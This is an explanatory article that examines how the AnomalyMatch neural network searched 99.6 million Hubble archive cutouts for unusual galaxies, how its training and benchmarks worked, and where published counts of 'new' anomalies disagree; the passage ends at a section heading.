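# The rare objects AnomalyMatch found in the Hubble archive

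## The Hubble archive and what counts as an anomaly

On 27 January 2026 the European Space Agency (ESA) announced that two of its researchers, David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez, had searched nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope archive and found close to 1,400 unusual-looking objects. According to ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), more than 800 of them had not been described in the scientific literature before, though both totals depend on how the objects are counted. O'Ryan and Gómez ranked the images with their own neural network, AnomalyMatch, and then inspected the top-ranked ones by eye.

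Most of the objects that O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) list in *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts* are galaxies. By far the largest class is galaxies merging with or disturbing one another. The next largest is gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of a nearer galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into an arc or ring. There are smaller numbers of jellyfish galaxies, which trail streamers of gas, and of galaxies with a ring or with huge clumps of young stars. A few entries are disks of dust and gas around young stars, where planets form. NASA's *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive* notes that these disks are in our own galaxy. Several dozen objects fit no class.

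O'Ryan and Gómez's preprint of the paper dates from 6 May 2025, months before the announcement. *Astronomy & Astrophysics* received the manuscript on 14 May and accepted it on 13 October, and Whalen reports in The Debrief that it was published on 16 December 2025. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) gives the day of the announcement as the publication date, which is about six weeks too late.

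### What a Hubble image contains

Hubble photographs specific objects that astronomers apply to observe, rather than sweeping the sky, but each picture also includes everything else in the frame. For the camera used here, the frame is 202 arcseconds wide, about a ninth of the width of the full Moon. It includes foreground stars in our own galaxy and, in most directions, many faint galaxies behind the target. In CERN Courier's *A thousand anomalies hiding in plain sight* (2026), O'Ryan and Gómez write that every exposure "contains far more than its intended target". The astronomer who requested the picture often had no reason to look at the rest.

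The search used cutouts, small images 7.5 arcseconds a side, each cropped around one source in an existing catalogue. About 700 cutouts would tile a single Hubble frame, so an unusual object in a cutout is either something an astronomer chose to observe, in which case a paper about it probably exists, or something that happened to lie in the background.

Redshift is a measure of how far in the background a galaxy lies and how far back in time we see it. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to us, and astronomers write the amount of stretching as z, where 1 + z is the wavelength we receive divided by the wavelength the galaxy emitted. At z = 1, the wavelength has doubled and the light has been travelling for nearly 8 billion years.

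To measure redshift well, an astronomer spreads the light into a spectrum and finds the known lines of elements such as hydrogen and oxygen at shifted positions. The Hubble search had no spectra. All its images came through one filter, F814W, which passes a broad band of red and near-infrared light around 814 nanometres. The detector records only how much of that light falls on each pixel, producing a grey image. Such an image is good for studying morphology, the visible shape and structure of an object, but measuring colour requires comparing brightness through at least two filters. Measuring distance requires a spectrum, though images through several filters can give a rougher estimate. In a single grey image, a small faint smudge may be a modest galaxy fairly close by or a large one much farther away, and two galaxies that seem to touch may be billions of light-years apart.

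The missing information is often unavailable elsewhere. O'Ryan, Merín and colleagues (2023) made the cutouts for an earlier project, a catalogue of 21,926 systems of interacting galaxies described in *Harnessing the Hubble Space Telescope Archives*. When they looked these systems up in the standard databases, 3,037 had a measured redshift, about one in seven. Only 1,336 had measurements in the three filters they used to make colour pictures.

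Distance also affects how a galaxy's shape appears. Light that reaches the camera at 814 nanometres from a galaxy at z = 1 was emitted at 407 nanometres, near the violet end of the visible range. Beyond that redshift, the filter records mostly ultraviolet light, which comes largely from young, hot stars. O'Ryan and colleagues warn that a tail of older stars may then not show up in the image, and that a single galaxy with a few bright star-forming clumps may look like several galaxies colliding. Knowing the redshift would help in judging a galaxy's shape, but it is usually unavailable.

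Galaxy clusters and dark matter come up throughout the catalogue. A galaxy cluster is a group of hundreds or thousands of galaxies held together by gravity, with thin, very hot gas between them. That gas can strip gas from a galaxy moving through it, which is how jellyfish galaxies form, and the cluster's mass can bend the light of whatever lies behind. Most of that mass is dark matter, which emits no light and can be detected only through its gravitational pull on visible matter and light. Lenses are unusually valuable for studying it because the shape of an arc depends on all the mass in front of it, dark or not. NASA's *Advanced Camera for Surveys* describes how a survey of 25 clusters, made with the camera used here and a newer one, mapped their dark matter.

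### Which part of Hubble's record the search covered

The images in this search cover far less time than Hubble has spent in orbit since 1990. In the press releases, O'Ryan gives the telescope's full span, saying that its archival observations "now stretch back 35 years".

All of them came from the Wide Field Channel of the Advanced Camera for Surveys, which astronauts installed in March 2002, so none date from Hubble's first twelve years. There is also a gap from January 2007, when electronics failures shut the channel down, to May 2009, when astronauts restored it, according to *Tools and Status*, a page from the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs Hubble's science operations.

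The end date is harder to determine because neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 one names the version of the Hubble Source Catalogue that supplied the positions of the cutouts. The catalogue lists everything that software had detected in Hubble images. Both papers cite the article that describes version 1, but STScI suggests that citation to users of later versions too, so it doesn't identify the version used. According to STScI's *Hubble Source Catalog Version 4 Frequently Asked Questions*, version 1 drew on images public by 1 June 2014, version 2 on those public by 9 June 2015 and version 3 on those public by 1 October 2017. Version 4 adds eight years of observations, but it came out on 30 June 2026 (STScI, *Version 4 of the Hubble Source Catalog*, 2026), long after O'Ryan and Gómez had finished.

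So the sources date from 2002 to 2017 at the latest. That is about 13 years of camera operation, excluding the gap, or about ten if the list was version 1. If Hubble returned to a field already in the catalogue, the picture may come from a later exposure, but a field that Hubble first photographed in 2020, for example, is not in the search. The Hubble Legacy Archive, the collection named in the paper's title, has the same limit. According to STScI's *Hubble Legacy Archive* page, it holds no observations acquired after 1 October 2017, although O'Ryan and Gómez describe it as containing all Hubble observations.

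Within those years, the search used only images taken by one camera through one filter. O'Ryan and colleagues chose F814W because it had the most finished image files, 9,527 compared with about 6,000 for the next filter. O'Ryan and Gómez put the total at about 10,000 observations. For comparison, version 3 of the source catalogue draws on 75,443 single-filter images, including 21,135 from the Wide Field Channel across all its filters. NASA's statement that the search ran "across the entire dataset" and the paper's phrase "the entire Hubble Legacy Archive" both overstate what was searched.

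The images behind version 3, from all cameras, also cover only 40.3 square degrees, about a thousandth of the sky, and they are clustered where astronomers chose to point. The interacting galaxies in the 2023 catalogue are concentrated in the fields of a few big surveys, such as the Cosmic Evolution Survey (COSMOS). The choice of data therefore makes the sample differ from the population at large (a selection effect), so dividing the number of lenses on the list by the number of cutouts does not give the fraction of galaxies that act as lenses.

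### Why rare objects matter, and how astronomers used to find them

A collision between two galaxies takes hundreds of millions of years or more, so we see each one at only a single moment. Astronomers reconstruct the sequence by observing many collisions at different stages and putting them in order. The briefer a stage is, the fewer galaxies are going through it at any one time, and the more images somebody has to search to find an example. In a collisional ring galaxy, one galaxy has passed straight through the disk of another, and a wave of star formation is spreading outward from the point of impact. These galaxies are rare because the ring is short-lived and forms only when the collision is closely aligned.

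Other objects are rare because they depend on how galaxies line up as seen from Earth. A gravitational lens needs two galaxies almost exactly in line, though neither has to be remarkable. The alignment lets astronomers weigh the nearer galaxy and see the farther one magnified, and they have few other ways to do either. Overlapping galaxies are a less dramatic case, in which light from the rear galaxy shines through the front one and reveals its dust.

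Some of these rare objects are much rarer than others. O'Ryan and Gómez list published samples of no more than 25 edge-on planet-forming disks, fewer than 200 lensed quasars (very bright galaxy cores whose light a nearer galaxy has split into several images), and a few thousand galaxy mergers. Finding even one more disk would therefore be more notable than finding one more merger, although a few hundred mergers at an unusual stage or distance might be useful.

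For most of the last century, experts found such objects by looking at images. O'Ryan and colleagues trace the catalogues of interacting galaxies back to Boris Vorontsov-Velyaminov in 1959 and Halton Arp in 1966. The largest set compiled by a single expert contains 2,565 systems. Volunteers later joined the search through Galaxy Zoo, a website where members of the public classify galaxies, and their votes yielded a catalogue of 3,003 interacting galaxies. Volunteers were also the first to notice the "Green Peas", compact galaxies forming stars at an extreme rate. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) give that example in *SNAD* and also note how much astronomy owes to luck. Jocelyn Bell and Antony Hewish were not looking for pulsars when they discovered them in 1967, and the satellites that discovered gamma-ray bursts were monitoring for secret nuclear tests.

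None of this scales well. A person looking at one cutout per second without a break would need a little over three years to get through all 99.6 million. O'Ryan and Gómez also criticize the inconsistency of human labels. Galaxy Zoo let volunteers mark a galaxy as "odd", but people disagree about what is odd, and a volunteer may miss what a specialist would spot.

ESA/Hubble calls the new search the first systematic one for anomalies in the archive, which is fair if "anomalies" means unusual shapes in general. O'Ryan and colleagues had already run a different neural network over the same kind of F814W image in 2023, but they were looking for interacting galaxies. While removing the network's mistakes by eye, O'Ryan set aside other objects of interest as "gems", including 189 lenses or lensing galaxies and 221 overlapping pairs. Searching for unusual shapes in general was not the later project's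 original plan either.

### What makes an object an anomaly

In the published paper, O'Ryan and Gómez define an anomaly as an astrophysical object with "morphological characteristics which deviate notably from the general population". This makes shape the only criterion, whereas their preprint counted any outlier and treated unusual shape as just the main way to qualify.

An anomaly in this sense is an object that looks unusual, even if it is neither new nor puzzling. Physicists understand gravitational lensing very well, but a lens still qualifies because a galaxy with a bright arc around it looks unlike most galaxies. A galaxy with a bizarre spectrum but a plain round shape does not qualify. De Bonis and colleagues (2026), in the same journal, reserve the word for objects that are rare and unexpected as well as deviant. It is hard to call a merger unexpected, since astronomers find some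 in any deep image.

The SNAD team searches records of changing brightness for unusual stars and explosions. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues define an outlier as whatever an algorithm scores as unusual, and an anomaly as something of scientific interest. In one of the team's searches, 68 percent of the outliers came from faulty data and so were not anomalies. The team sorts anomalies into three groups: things no theory predicts, things theory predicts but nobody has confirmed, and known types with few known members. Almost everything O'Ryan and Gómez could identify belongs in the third group. The SNAD team would keep a type in that group only while its known members remain scarce, which makes it doubtful that mergers belong there.

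Pruzhinskaya and colleagues also argue that the definition of an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. They note that a supernova specialist may overlook a feature that anyone working on pulsating stars would see at once, and that a common event can be rare in a particular dataset. The Hubble list supports both points.

O'Ryan alone assigned the final classes, and he and Gómez acknowledge that some of the objects they could not classify may be of kinds they have limited expertise in. In practice, they also required an anomaly to be useful to astronomers, which their definition does not mention. Some high-scoring images showed dense star fields or camera artefacts. O'Ryan and Gómez agree that many of these are anomalous compared with the rest of the data, but they classed them as "nominal" (ordinary) because such images are of little value to astronomers.

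O'Ryan and Gómez first set out to find edge-on planet-forming disks, starting with three examples. Few such disks appear in F814W images, but galaxy mergers and lenses often ranked near the top, so they widened the search to include both. They write that in future searches for one particular kind of object, they would train the network to treat galaxy mergers as ordinary.

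## How 99.6 million images became a list of 1,339

O'Ryan and Gómez reused the cutouts from the 2023 search for interacting galaxies, along with that project's choices about which sources to include and how to crop them.

### From source catalogue to cutouts

O'Ryan and colleagues took source positions from the Hubble Source Catalogue because detecting the sources again in about 10,000 large Hubble images would have taken a lot of computing. In *Version 1 of the Hubble Source Catalog*, Whitmore, Allam and colleagues (2016) explain how they built it. For each visit Hubble made to a field, they added the exposures through all filters into one deep image. They then used a program called SExtractor to find patches of light that stood out from the background, usually by at least three times the noise. Finally, they matched the lists from different visits by position so that repeated detections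 of one object would share a number.

O'Ryan and colleagues kept only sources that the catalogue flags as extended, meaning that their light is more spread out than a single star's. They wanted to keep galaxies and drop stars, but this filter fails where stars are crowded. In images of the Andromeda galaxy, the Magellanic Clouds and globular clusters, the software blends neighbouring stars into one extended source. Many of the cutouts therefore show only a dense field of stars, and the network had to learn to rank them low.

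The selection yielded 99.6 million sources. O'Ryan and colleagues reported 126 million in 2023, and the later paper does not explain the difference. Both totals exceed the roughly 80 million detections from all cameras in version 1 of the catalogue, so the positions must come from version 2 or version 3.

Every cutout is 150 pixels square. Using a single size simplified processing, but the largest galaxies fill the frame and show little detail, and the network gave them low scores. A merger that extends beyond the frame could still score well if its tidal features fell inside. To save storage, O'Ryan and colleagues kept the cutouts as greyscale JPEGs, which lose some detail in compression. They also set the brightness scale to bring out each galaxy's main shape, which made its faintest outskirts harder to see.

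Large galaxies cause a further problem, which O'Ryan and Gómez call shredding. The catalogue may list each bright clump in a spiral galaxy as a separate source, along with background galaxies that shine through the disk and a few sources that do not exist. Each entry gets its own cutout, centred on a different part of the same galaxy, so the largest galaxies could appear up to five times. Beyond a redshift of about 0.2, where galaxies look smaller, shredding was less common, though a minority of galaxies still appeared up to three times.

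O'Ryan and colleagues could have used the catalogue's own matching numbers to remove some of these duplicates at the start. They chose not to, because doing so might have combined two colliding galaxies, or the two cores of a nearly completed merger, into one entry. The duplicates stayed in until after the scoring.

### Building the training set

The first training set had 131 images: three edge-on planet-forming disks and 128 nominal images. The nominal images, which O'Ryan and Gómez picked by eye from a random selection, included single galaxies, star fields and camera artefacts. After a round of training, the software scored a pool of unlabelled images and displayed the highest-ranked ones. The user marked images as anomalous or nominal, which added them to the training set, and then retrained the network, a process called active learning.

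In *AnomalyMatch*, the companion paper on the software, Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues (2025) report that one or two labelled examples are enough to push a given type of artefact down the ranking. O'Ryan and Gómez used the same loop to widen the search beyond disks, just by labelling mergers and lenses as anomalies.

The final training set held 1,400 images: 1,025 nominal images and 375 anomalies, of which 178 were mergers and 63 were lenses. This mix matters because the network gives high scores to images that resemble its examples. Mergers made up 47 percent of both the training anomalies and the final list. That may be partly because mergers are common, but the agreement is a reason not to read the list as a census of unusual galaxies.

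Some training images are also on the final list. The network gave high scores to lensed quasars before the training set contained any. O'Ryan and Gómez then added one to the training set and found four more. All five are on the list. They do not say how many of the other 374 training anomalies are on it.

### How the network learns from unlabelled images

A network trained on so few images can memorise them. AnomalyMatch therefore also learns from unlabelled images, using a method called FixMatch. The network is EfficientNet-Lite0, a compact image classifier. It was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it does not have to learn basic visual features from galaxies alone.

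At each step, training adjusts the network's internal values to reduce a single number, the loss:

L = L_sup + λL_unsup

The supervised part, L_sup, measures errors on labelled images. If the network gives an image the score p, the loss is −ln p when the label is "anomaly" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "nominal". An anomaly scored 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one scored 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The unsupervised part, L_unsup, measures inconsistency on unlabelled images, and λ sets its weight. Gómez and colleagues set λ to 1, so the two parts are weighted equally.

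Because anomalies are scarce, the software also oversamples them, drawing them more often than their share of the training set. Gómez and colleagues trained in batches of 16 images. With three disks among 131 images, about seven in ten batches would contain no disk without oversampling, and the network could reach a low loss by scoring every image as nominal.

Suppose an unlabelled image shows a plain elliptical galaxy. The software makes a lightly altered copy, flipped left to right or slightly cropped, and the network gives it a score of 0.02, which means 98 percent confidence that the image is nominal. This exceeds the 95 percent threshold, so the software uses "nominal" as the correct answer, or pseudo-label, for this step. It then makes a heavily altered copy, perhaps rotated, sheared and changed in brightness, which the network scores at 0.30. The loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, and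 training adjusts the network so that a similarly distorted copy would score closer to 0 next time. If the first score had been 0.60, neither answer would have reached 95 percent, and the image would have added nothing to the loss in that step.

Astrobites' *1,339 of These Are Not Like the Others* compares this to a student who changes the practice questions slightly and checks that the answers are still right. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes the student has an answer key. In FixMatch the altered images have no labels, so the network trains on its own first prediction whenever its confidence is high enough. If the network confidently scores a real lens as nominal, training reinforces the mistake until somebody labels a similar image correctly.

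Nearly all the pseudo-labels in the Hubble search must have been "nominal". The final training used about 99,000 unlabelled images. If these were a random sample, only about five were among the 5,000 cutouts that later ranked highest. From the unlabelled images, the network probably learned mainly how varied ordinary images are, while it learned about anomalies mostly from the 375 labelled examples.

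### Scoring, ranking and removing duplicates

The final training took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Scoring all 99.6 million cutouts then took 2.5 days, at about 460 images per second, with speed limited mainly by loading the images into memory. ESA/Hubble's figure of two and a half days for the search covers only this scoring, not the time spent making the cutouts, labelling the training set and inspecting the results.

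Most cutouts scored close to 0. O'Ryan and Gómez ranked them by score and took the top 5,000, about 1 in 20,000. They set no threshold for calling an object anomalous because the scores are not calibrated, so 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that an object is anomalous. Their preprint described the scores as falling into two distinct groups, which would have offered a natural cutoff, but the published paper drops that description. They give no reason for stopping at 5,000, and the next few thousand may have been almost as interesting.

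They then merged cutouts that lay within 10 arcseconds of each other, which left 1,339 objects. One passage of the paper says they inspected all 5,000 cutouts by eye, but the fuller account says they merged them first so that the expert wouldn't look at the same object repeatedly.

Each surviving object had an average of 3.7 cutouts among the 5,000. That average is high if shredding produces at most five copies of the largest galaxies and three of a minority of smaller ones. Neighbouring sources probably account for some of the extra cutouts. In 2023, O'Ryan and colleagues noticed that their network gave high scores to images with an interacting galaxy anywhere in them, even when the central source was ordinary. In the later search, the long arcs around galaxy clusters likewise appeared in more than one high-scoring cutout. Repeat visits by Hubble may have added more copies, because each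 visit produces its own source list.

The 10-arcsecond limit is wider than those O'Ryan and colleagues used in 2023. They first merged sources within 1.5 arcseconds of each other, then widened the limit to 5 after finding more duplicates by eye. Two 7.5-arcsecond square cutouts with parallel sides can overlap only if their centres are less than 10.6 arcseconds apart, so a limit of 10 removes nearly every case of one small object appearing in two cutouts. O'Ryan and Gómez separately used wider images to check that each of the larger arcs was unique.

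The drawback is that two different anomalies within 10 arcseconds of each other become one entry. O'Ryan and Gómez thought this unlikely, and a rough calculation supports them. Version 1 of the source catalogue includes 21 square degrees of images from this camera. If 1,339 objects were scattered at random over that area, there would be about one such pair. Galaxies cluster, so the real number is probably higher, especially in crowded cluster centres.

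O'Ryan then classified the 1,339 objects by their shape and any published work on them. After the 2023 project, which also relied on O'Ryan's visual inspection, a recheck of random batches of 500 showed that about 3 percent of the catalogue was still contamination. O'Ryan and Gómez report no similar recheck or second classifier for the new list, so it is unclear how often another expert would have chosen a different class.

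### What the benchmarks measure

Gómez and colleagues tested AnomalyMatch on images that already had labels, in work that a journal accepted in June 2026. One set was GalaxyMNIST, which has 10,000 images split equally among smooth round galaxies, smooth cigar-shaped galaxies, edge-on disks and spirals without a bar. They treated each class in turn as the "anomalies", so a quarter of the images were anomalous. They gave the software ten labelled examples of that class and 30 of the others, then simulated three rounds of expert labelling. The software achieved an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.77, averaged over the four classes.

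Both measures summarise the quality of a ranking in one number:

- **AUROC** is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- **AUPRC** is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of flagged images that really are anomalies, against recall, the share of all anomalies that have been caught. Guessing gives a value close to the proportion of anomalies in the data, which is 0.25 for GalaxyMNIST.

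The scores behind these averages varied widely by galaxy type. For round galaxies, the AUROC was 0.98 and the AUPRC 0.95. For cigar-shaped galaxies, which are easy to confuse with edge-on disks, they were 0.74 and 0.51.

A more realistic test used about 65,000 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo. Galaxies that at least 90 percent of volunteers had marked as odd counted as anomalies, and they made up a little over 1 percent of the total. The average AUROC was still 0.83, but the average AUPRC was only 0.12. When AnomalyMatch started with six labelled anomalies, which is closest to how the Hubble search began, about 22 of the 100 top-ranked images were anomalies, compared with about 39 when it started with 200.

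With 200 labelled anomalies, AnomalyMatch performed comparably to Astronomaly, an established program that also learns from a user's feedback. Astronomaly found somewhat more of the odd galaxies near the top of the ranking, while AnomalyMatch found more further down. Some of AnomalyMatch's apparent errors may be due to incorrect labels. The images it ranked high but the volunteers had not classed as odd include a galaxy with a ring around its poles and many overlapping galaxies, and a lot of these had fallen just short of the 90 percent mark.

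The AUPRC was so much lower than the AUROC mainly because anomalies were rare. The share of flagged images that are wrong also depends on how rare anomalies are, so none of these figures gives an error rate for the Hubble search. Suppose a network catches 80 percent of anomalies and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary images. In a set like GalaxyMNIST, it would flag 2,000 anomalies and 75 ordinary galaxies, so 96 percent of the flagged images would be anomalies. Among 100 million images with one anomaly in every 10,000, the same network would flag 8,000 anomalies and about a million ordinary images, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged images would be anomalies.

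O'Ryan and Gómez cite the companion paper's finding that almost all images with scores in the top 1 percent are anomalies. That holds for GalaxyMNIST, but the top 1 percent of the Hubble cutouts would be about a million images, and they examined only about the top 5,000.

The simulated expert in these tests also never mislabelled an image, which Gómez and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Nobody knows how many anomalies the 99.6 million cutouts contain, so nobody can calculate what share the search found. O'Ryan and Gómez could directly count only one kind of error, the ordinary objects on the final list, which O'Ryan put at 163.

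### Which parts of an image raised the score

To see which parts of an image affected the network's score, O'Ryan and Gómez analyzed five images with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel raised or lowered the score. In an image of a lens, the most important pixels lay along the arc, not on the galaxy inside it. In a merger they covered the tidal features, and in a planet-forming disk they traced its butterfly shape. In a low-scoring star field, most of the influential pixels lowered the score.

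O'Ryan and Gómez conclude that the network bases its scores on the objects in an image rather than on an unrelated property such as noise. The maps support this for the images shown, but five chosen examples cannot rule out that the network scores some of the other 99.6 million images differently.

The fifth image was a false positive, an ordinary galaxy with a high score. The important pixels covered its bright core and a loosely wound spiral arm that stretched towards a small neighbour, possibly a satellite galaxy. Such an arm looks much like the tail of stars that a collision pulls out. The network had responded to a feature that often indicates a merger, and a person looking at the same small grey image could easily have made the same mistake.

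## How many are real anomalies, and how many are new

O'Ryan judged 1,176 of the 1,339 objects to be anomalies and the other 163 to be ordinary. About 750 of the anomalies, or 64 percent, had no match in the literature search. These are the safest totals to repeat. The press releases give higher ones, and some figures in the published paper are inconsistent with each other.

O'Ryan and Gómez published the counts for each class in the table, but not the totals or the last column, which is the number found minus the number referenced.

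| Class | Found | Referenced | Unreferenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging galaxy | 629 | 212 | 417 |
| Odd galaxy | 164 | 60 | 104 |
| Nominal (ordinary) galaxy | 163 | 60 | 103 |
| Gravitational lens | 140 | 54 | 86 |
| Unknown morphology | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Overlapping galaxy | 39 | 26 | 13 |
| Gravitational arc (lensing by a cluster) | 39 | 19 | 20 |
| Jellyfish galaxy | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| High-redshift galaxy | 28 | 7 | 21 |
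| Galaxy with a jet | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Ring galaxy | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Clumpy galaxy | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Galaxy with an active nucleus (a black hole taking in matter) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Lensed quasar | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Collisional ring galaxy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Edge-on planet-forming disk | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Galaxy with a supernova | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Submillimetre galaxy (very dusty) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum of all rows** | **1,336** | **484** | **852** |
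| **Sum without nominal galaxies** | **1,173** | **424** | **749** |

### Real anomalies and false positives

The table's rows add up to 1,336, three short of the stated total of 1,339. O'Ryan and Gómez's description of their July 2025 data release probably explains the difference. It lists two more jellyfish galaxies (37 instead of 35) and one globular cluster (a dense ball of stars), a class missing from the table. The globular cluster would also explain why they refer to 19 classes when their table has 18 rows.

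The description gives a total of 1,176 anomalies, but its class counts add up to only 1,054. Nearly all of the gap comes from listing 43 odd galaxies instead of 164. The unknown class also has 43 objects, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. The file sizes also suggest 164 is correct. The two largest sets of images after the merger set take up 1.8 and 1.5 megabytes, which fits 164 odd galaxies and 140 lenses, while 43 images would need only about half a megabyte. With 164 odd galaxies, and two supernova hosts as in the paper instead of one, the counts add up to exactly 1,176.

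The press releases give a higher count of anomalies than the paper, in which 163 of the 1,339 objects are ordinary. According to ESA/Hubble, O'Ryan and Gómez inspected the top-rated sources and found that "more than 1300 were true anomalies". NASA also reports that they confirmed more than 1,300, and the caption to ESA/Hubble's *Astrophysical anomalies from Hubble's archive* (2026) gives the number confirmed as almost 1,400.

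The mistake probably began with O'Ryan and Gómez, who often call the whole list anomalies, both in the paper and in CERN Courier, where they write of "1339 unique astrophysical anomalies". "Confirmed" is also too strong, because most of the objects were classified from a single grey image. In the data release, O'Ryan and Gómez ask readers to treat every unreferenced object as a candidate. Astrobites repeats the total of 1,339 anomalies but warns that the labels need follow-up observations.

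The false-positive rate is 163 out of 1,339, or 12 percent, which O'Ryan and Gómez round to about 10. The rate depends heavily on where O'Ryan drew the line between odd and ordinary. Most of the 163 nominal objects show some sign of merging but are too small to classify with confidence, so a few may be real mergers. O'Ryan and Gómez also describe the 164 odd galaxies as close to nominal, with some unusual features. A stricter reviewer could reject those as well, which would double the false-positive rate to 24 percent and leave 1,012 anomalies.

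The 12 percent also leaves out objects that O'Ryan put in the wrong class. If a supposed lens is really a spiral galaxy with a bright, curved arm, it still counts as an anomaly in these totals. Only the later tests of each class can show how common such mistakes are.

### Training images on the list

The false-positive rate looks worse if many of the 1,339 objects were training images, as at least one lensed quasar was. O'Ryan and Gómez don't describe removing the training images from the ranking. The network had been trained to score 375 labelled anomalies close to 1, so many of them probably ranked near the top.

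If all 375 training anomalies made the final list, they would make up 28 percent of it, leaving 964 objects whose labels the network had not learned. The 163 false positives would be 17 percent of those 964. That percentage is an upper limit, because some training anomalies may have ranked too low or merged with a neighbour when O'Ryan and Gómez removed duplicates.

Most of the anomalies in the training set can still reasonably count as finds, since O'Ryan and Gómez came across them during earlier rounds of training. But because a person had already labelled these images, they are poor evidence that the final network can recognise anomalies by itself.

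The distinction matters most in the smallest classes. In CERN Courier, O'Ryan and Gómez write that the network identified all five lensed quasars without having any in its training set, but according to the paper, one of the five was a training image. The paper is also unclear about whether the two planet-forming disks were among the three that started the search. O'Ryan and Gómez call them "further" disks in a caption, which suggests they were not, but elsewhere they explain that they found no new disks partly because the known ones had become part of the training set.

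### How many had no published record

O'Ryan and Gómez write that 811 of the 1,339 objects, about 65 percent, do not appear in the literature, but 811 is 61 percent of 1,339. Their preprint gave 810 objects, also as 65 percent. Neither count matches the table, where the unreferenced objects add up to 852, or 749 without the nominal ones. The three objects missing from the table could raise 749 to 752 at most.

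The percentage matches the table more closely than the count does, because 64 percent of the objects are unreferenced with or without the nominal ones. O'Ryan and Gómez do not explain the count of 811, but it is 65 percent of about 1,250, which may have been the number of anomalies before they reclassified some lens candidates as nominal.

The "more than 800" in the press releases therefore holds for the whole list, but ESA/Hubble applies it to the true anomalies, for which the table gives about 750. O'Ryan and Gómez report "1176 newly found anomalies" in their introduction, but that total includes the 424 that the table lists as referenced.

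About 63 percent of the nominal objects are unreferenced, almost the same share as for the anomalies. An object's absence from the literature is therefore very weak evidence that it is unusual. Astronomers have probably never written about most of the faint galaxies in the background of Hubble images. A random selection of these galaxies might well have matched or exceeded the 65 percent that O'Ryan and Gómez present as a sign of AnomalyMatch's "exceptional potential".

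The paper's introduction lists 138 lens candidates, 417 mergers and 18 jellyfish galaxies. The merger and jellyfish figures include only unreferenced objects, so the lens figure presumably does too, but the abstract and the table both give 86. The 138 is left over from an earlier version of the preprint. According to the data release's version history, O'Ryan and Gómez revised the list of lens candidates after feedback from the community, in the version that accompanied their journal submission.

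The revision cut the number of new lens candidates by 52, or 38 percent, to 86, which is the figure to use. A change that large shows how provisional classification by eye can be. The counts of new mergers and jellyfish galaxies stayed the same, but O'Ryan and Gómez do not mention similar community feedback on those classes.

### What the literature search could miss

To find out whether each object was already known, O'Ryan and Gómez searched SIMBAD, a database in Strasbourg that links astronomical objects to papers about them. They looked for entries within 3 arcseconds of the object's position and checked whether SIMBAD linked them to any published work. They then followed up in ESASky, an ESA website that displays images and catalogues for any part of the sky.

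The search circle, with a radius of 3 arcseconds, covers only about half the area of a cutout, so the search could miss a paper about something plainly visible in the image. This is most likely for large galaxies, because the Hubble Source Catalogue may give the position of a clump in a spiral arm while SIMBAD gives the position of the galaxy's centre. Gravitational arcs pose a similar problem because they can lie tens of arcseconds from the centre of the cluster that produces them. For some mergers too large for the cutout, O'Ryan and Gómez found papers by widening the view in ESASky. They do not say whether they did this for every object without a match.

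SIMBAD also does not include every row of every large catalogue. O'Ryan's *Interacting galaxies from HST archives* (2023) lists 21,926 interacting systems from the same collection of cutouts, but the earliest data files in the Strasbourg data centre's directory for it date from 6 May 2025, the same day as the preprint. The centre may not have had the catalogue when O'Ryan and Gómez ran their search, so some of the 417 "new" mergers could be systems that O'Ryan had already published. O'Ryan and Gómez do not say how many systems appear in both lists, although comparing the positions would be straightforward. Some of the finds may also overlap with the lenses that volunteers found, reported in *Hubble Asteroid Hunter. II* (2022).

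The search can also make an object look better known than it is. Any published work counts, so a galaxy may count as referenced because it is listed in a distance survey, even if nobody had noticed that it was merging. A paper about an unrelated object within 3 arcseconds would have the same effect unless O'Ryan caught the mismatch in ESASky.

O'Ryan and Gómez define "referenced" in two ways. In the data release, it means that the object has appeared in earlier literature. In the paper's description of the same column, it means that O'Ryan used the literature to classify the object. An object can fit one definition but not the other, and the counts do not always match either. For example, the table lists four of the eight galaxies with active nuclei as referenced, but according to the text, all but one have a reference.

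In several classes, how O'Ryan classified the objects largely determined whether they could be new. Identifying a supernova or a planet-forming disk required other data, which O'Ryan took from published work, so every object in those classes is referenced. An object had to lack literature to be placed in the unknown class, so all 43 of its members are unreferenced.

### What "never documented" means

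ESA/Hubble said that more than 800 anomalies "had never been documented in the scientific literature." Apart from the number, this is close to what O'Ryan and Gómez tested. It would be more accurate to say that a literature search found no match for them, because such a search cannot prove that no record exists.

Other descriptions go further. NASA calls the six objects in its main picture "previously undiscovered", and the summary of NASA's release on the Space Telescope Science Institute's website states that hundreds of the objects "had never been seen before". Scientific American's headline is "AI reveals 800 never-before-seen 'cosmic anomalies' in old Hubble images". But an astronomer can notice an object without publishing anything about it, and if the object was the target of the observation, somebody chose to point Hubble at it.

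In their releases, NASA and ESA/Hubble also count some well-known objects among the discoveries. Both include edge-on planet-forming disks, but the only two on the list were already in the literature.

Almost all the unreferenced anomalies are new examples of familiar types, or distorted galaxies that O'Ryan could describe only as odd. If the list contains a new kind of object, it is most likely among the 43 unknowns. O'Ryan tried to classify these using only the scheme in the paper and a single grey image of each, although NASA says they "defied existing classification schemes entirely". O'Ryan and Gómez think many of them could be jellyfish galaxies, but left these unclassified because they do not lie in a dense cluster.

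## Merging galaxies and pairs that only overlap

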